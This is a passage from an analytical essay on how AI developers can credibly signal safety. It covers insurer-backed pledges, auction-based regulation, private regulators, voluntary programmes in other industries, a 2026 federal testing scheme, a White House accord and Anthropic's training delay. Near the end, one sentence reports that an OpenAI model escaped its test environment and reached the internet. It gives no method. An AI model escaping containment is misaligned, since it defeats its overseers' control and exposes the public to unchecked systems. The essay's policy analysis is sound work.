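Here W is the provider's own capital and K is the insurer's. With no audits, q is zero and K drops out. In Bauer's main scenario, the range is almost three times as wide when the insurer always discovers the provider's competence as when it never audits. Yet the insurer has no reason of its own to audit, because the benefits go to the providers and their clients.

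Competent providers may also not volunteer even when the condition holds. In the same example, if clients assumed that anyone who made the pledge was incompetent, a competent provider would earn 0.017 by making it and 0.05 by doing nothing. Nobody would make the pledge, so clients would never learn that they were wrong. A regulator that wants volunteers might therefore have to explain what a certificate means before the first developer buys one.

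The model's requirement that the developer or a well-informed insurer bear the cost of risk applies directly to AI developers. Other parts of the model apply less well. A radiology practice's clients suffer from its mistakes and will pay more for competence, but most victims of a cyberattack with an AI model aren't the developer's customers, so the government might have to supply the reward, for example by giving preference in its own purchasing. In the last row of the table, a reward worth between $2.8 million and $8.2 million would attract only safe developers. Insurers would also find it harder to estimate the risk of a catastrophe than the rate of errors in medical reports, because they have few past cases to learn from. A pledge is also credible only up to the amount the developer and its insurer can pay.

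Still, unlike Ball's bargain, a pledge gives risky developers a reason to stay out on their own, because it costs them more while the reward can be the same for everyone. Ball's bargain offers protection from lawsuits, which is worth more to riskier developers, so the certifier has to keep them out.

### Rewards for exceeding the minimum

An ordinary licence gives a developer no reason to be safer than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. Developers submit models to a regulator, which rejects any below a minimum safety level. It then compares the remaining models in pairs and gives the developer of the safer one an extra reward. Economists call this an all-pay auction because all developers pay for their safety work whether they win or not.

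Bornstein and colleagues show that developers in this setup will submit models that exceed the minimum standard. In their experiments, compliance was about 20% higher and participation about 15% higher than under a simple minimum standard. However, the regulator has to be able to score safety accurately. If it scored only how often a model refused dangerous requests, developers would compete on refusals and might neglect security against theft.

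### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a market like the one Ball proposes, in which developers buy services from competing private regulators and the government sets the goals. It uses evolutionary game theory to model how companies and regulators change over time by copying whatever behaviour earns the most.

Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can be self-defeating. When regulators are vigilant, developers behave safely, so regulators earn no bounties and stop investing in better tests. Developers then notice that they can get away with more unsafe behavior.

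They recommend paying a regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. A regulator with only safe clients then still earns its fee and has a reason to stay vigilant. The government needs its own way of discovering what regulators missed, perhaps by reinspecting a sample of developers, because otherwise it would pay a careless regulator as much as a careful one.

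### Who joined voluntary programmes in other industries

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry wanted to show that it could regulate itself. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and contact with local communities.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. A heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to reduce its pollution. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation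 is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Dirty companies may have joined because they wanted to improve, so the first finding alone doesn't prove that they joined to hide their pollution. The slower improvement makes the charitable explanation less convincing.

*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes, covering chemicals, textiles, chemical distribution, and forestry and paper. Responsible Care again attracted the heavier polluters. The forestry programme attracted companies that polluted less than their peers, and its association had expelled members that didn't comply. A comparison of four programmes can't prove that expulsion made the difference, since the industries differ in many other ways. But the result fits the theory, because a polluter that expects to be publicly expelled has less reason to join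 than a clean company does.

Governments have run programmes for good performers too. From 2000 to 2009, the EPA's National Environmental Performance Track offered member plants fewer routine inspections, some flexibility in the agency's rules and public recognition. To join, a plant needed a good compliance record and an environmental management system, and it had to commit to a set of improvements. In 2007, the agency's inspector general checked 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments.

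Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found that the programme's members stood out less for their environmental performance than for their willingness to deal with the government and the public. An opt-in tier for AI could easily select for the same willingness, since a developer with a large policy team will find it easier to apply than an equally safe developer without one.

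### The voluntary federal testing scheme

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up an opt-in scheme for frontier AI. The scheme asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the scheme covers, and that the director of the National Security Agency has the final say. This tier therefore depends on what a model can do and has no compute threshold.

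In return, developers have their trade secrets protected and can help choose which trusted partners get early access. The government can't approve or block a release under the order, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Joining would burden a reckless developer little more than a careful one. Both would lose up to 30 days, and both could still release their models after a worrying test result. The reckless developer runs a greater risk that officials will find something alarming and pressure it in other ways, but it might face the same pressure if it stayed out. Mondaq's analysis suggests that the scheme may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

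Most leading US developers had agreed to government testing before the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had followed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that later in June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models too. When nearly every company joins and the government presses the rest, joining is weak evidence of a developer's type. The tests can still be useful because they may reveal dangers the developer hadn't found.

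Outsiders can't learn much from the scheme because its rules are secret. An official said in August that the administration had finalised them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public didn't know which models the framework covered.

### The White House accord

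The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, goes beyond testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

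According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The board committees are also due to meet by then.

A risky developer could meet these commitments without changing much. Each company can choose an auditor that suits it because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't appear to provide for expelling a company that falls short. In these respects it resembles Responsible Care more than the forestry programme.

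Staying out isn't very informative either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft, AMD and Palantir among the companies whose executives attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft had already agreed to let the government test its models, and AMD mainly makes chips.

The accord could become more informative if the auditors published comparable findings, because a careful developer would then have less to fear from signing than a reckless one. Companies' own risk reports are a weaker substitute. thezvi finds the existing reports valuable, partly because they contain embarrassing admissions, but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game.

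### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to align the model better and protect it against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

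Anthropic was also moving technical staff to safety work and setting up more secure computing systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

These steps cost more than signing an accord, but they signal safety only if they would cost a risky developer more than a safe one. If each week of delay costs a developer $50 million, a six-week delay costs $300 million, whether the developer is safe or risky. Both kinds of developer will make the announcement if it brings in enough customers, recruits or goodwill.

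A delay that lasts until a model meets a safety standard costs a careful developer less than a reckless one. At $50 million a week, a careful developer that needs six weeks to meet the standard loses $300 million, while a reckless one that needs 30 weeks loses $1.5 billion. Anthropic's delay partly works this way, because Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress isn't good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and a reckless developer in the same position could declare itself satisfied after six weeks. The condition would be harder for a reckless developer to copy if an embedded evaluator published its own verdict in January.

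Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay cost. A developer still waiting for chips could announce a delay it would have had anyway and present it as a sacrifice. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news or other parts of Amodei's plan may explain the rise, but it gives no sign that investors thought the delay would be expensive.

OpenAI has made comparable sacrifices in different circumstances. In September, it halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Only a developer with a finished model can give up sales by withholding it. But doing so also shows that the developer trained a model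 it considered unsafe, which outsiders could read as evidence of either caution or a problem.

Anthropic may not mind if other developers copy its practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract recruits and rivals adopt those practices to compete for them. Amodei says new employees are encouraged to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If every developer copied a practice, it would no longer distinguish the safe ones. The industry might still be safer, but only if developers copied the substance of the practice as well as the announcement.

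The delay will probably have little direct effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate comes from a model of future progress with wide uncertainty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

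It predicts a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If developers kept to the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. Because a legal requirement would bind all developers, compliance wouldn't show which ones are careful, but the requirement would slow down reckless developers that would never have volunteered.
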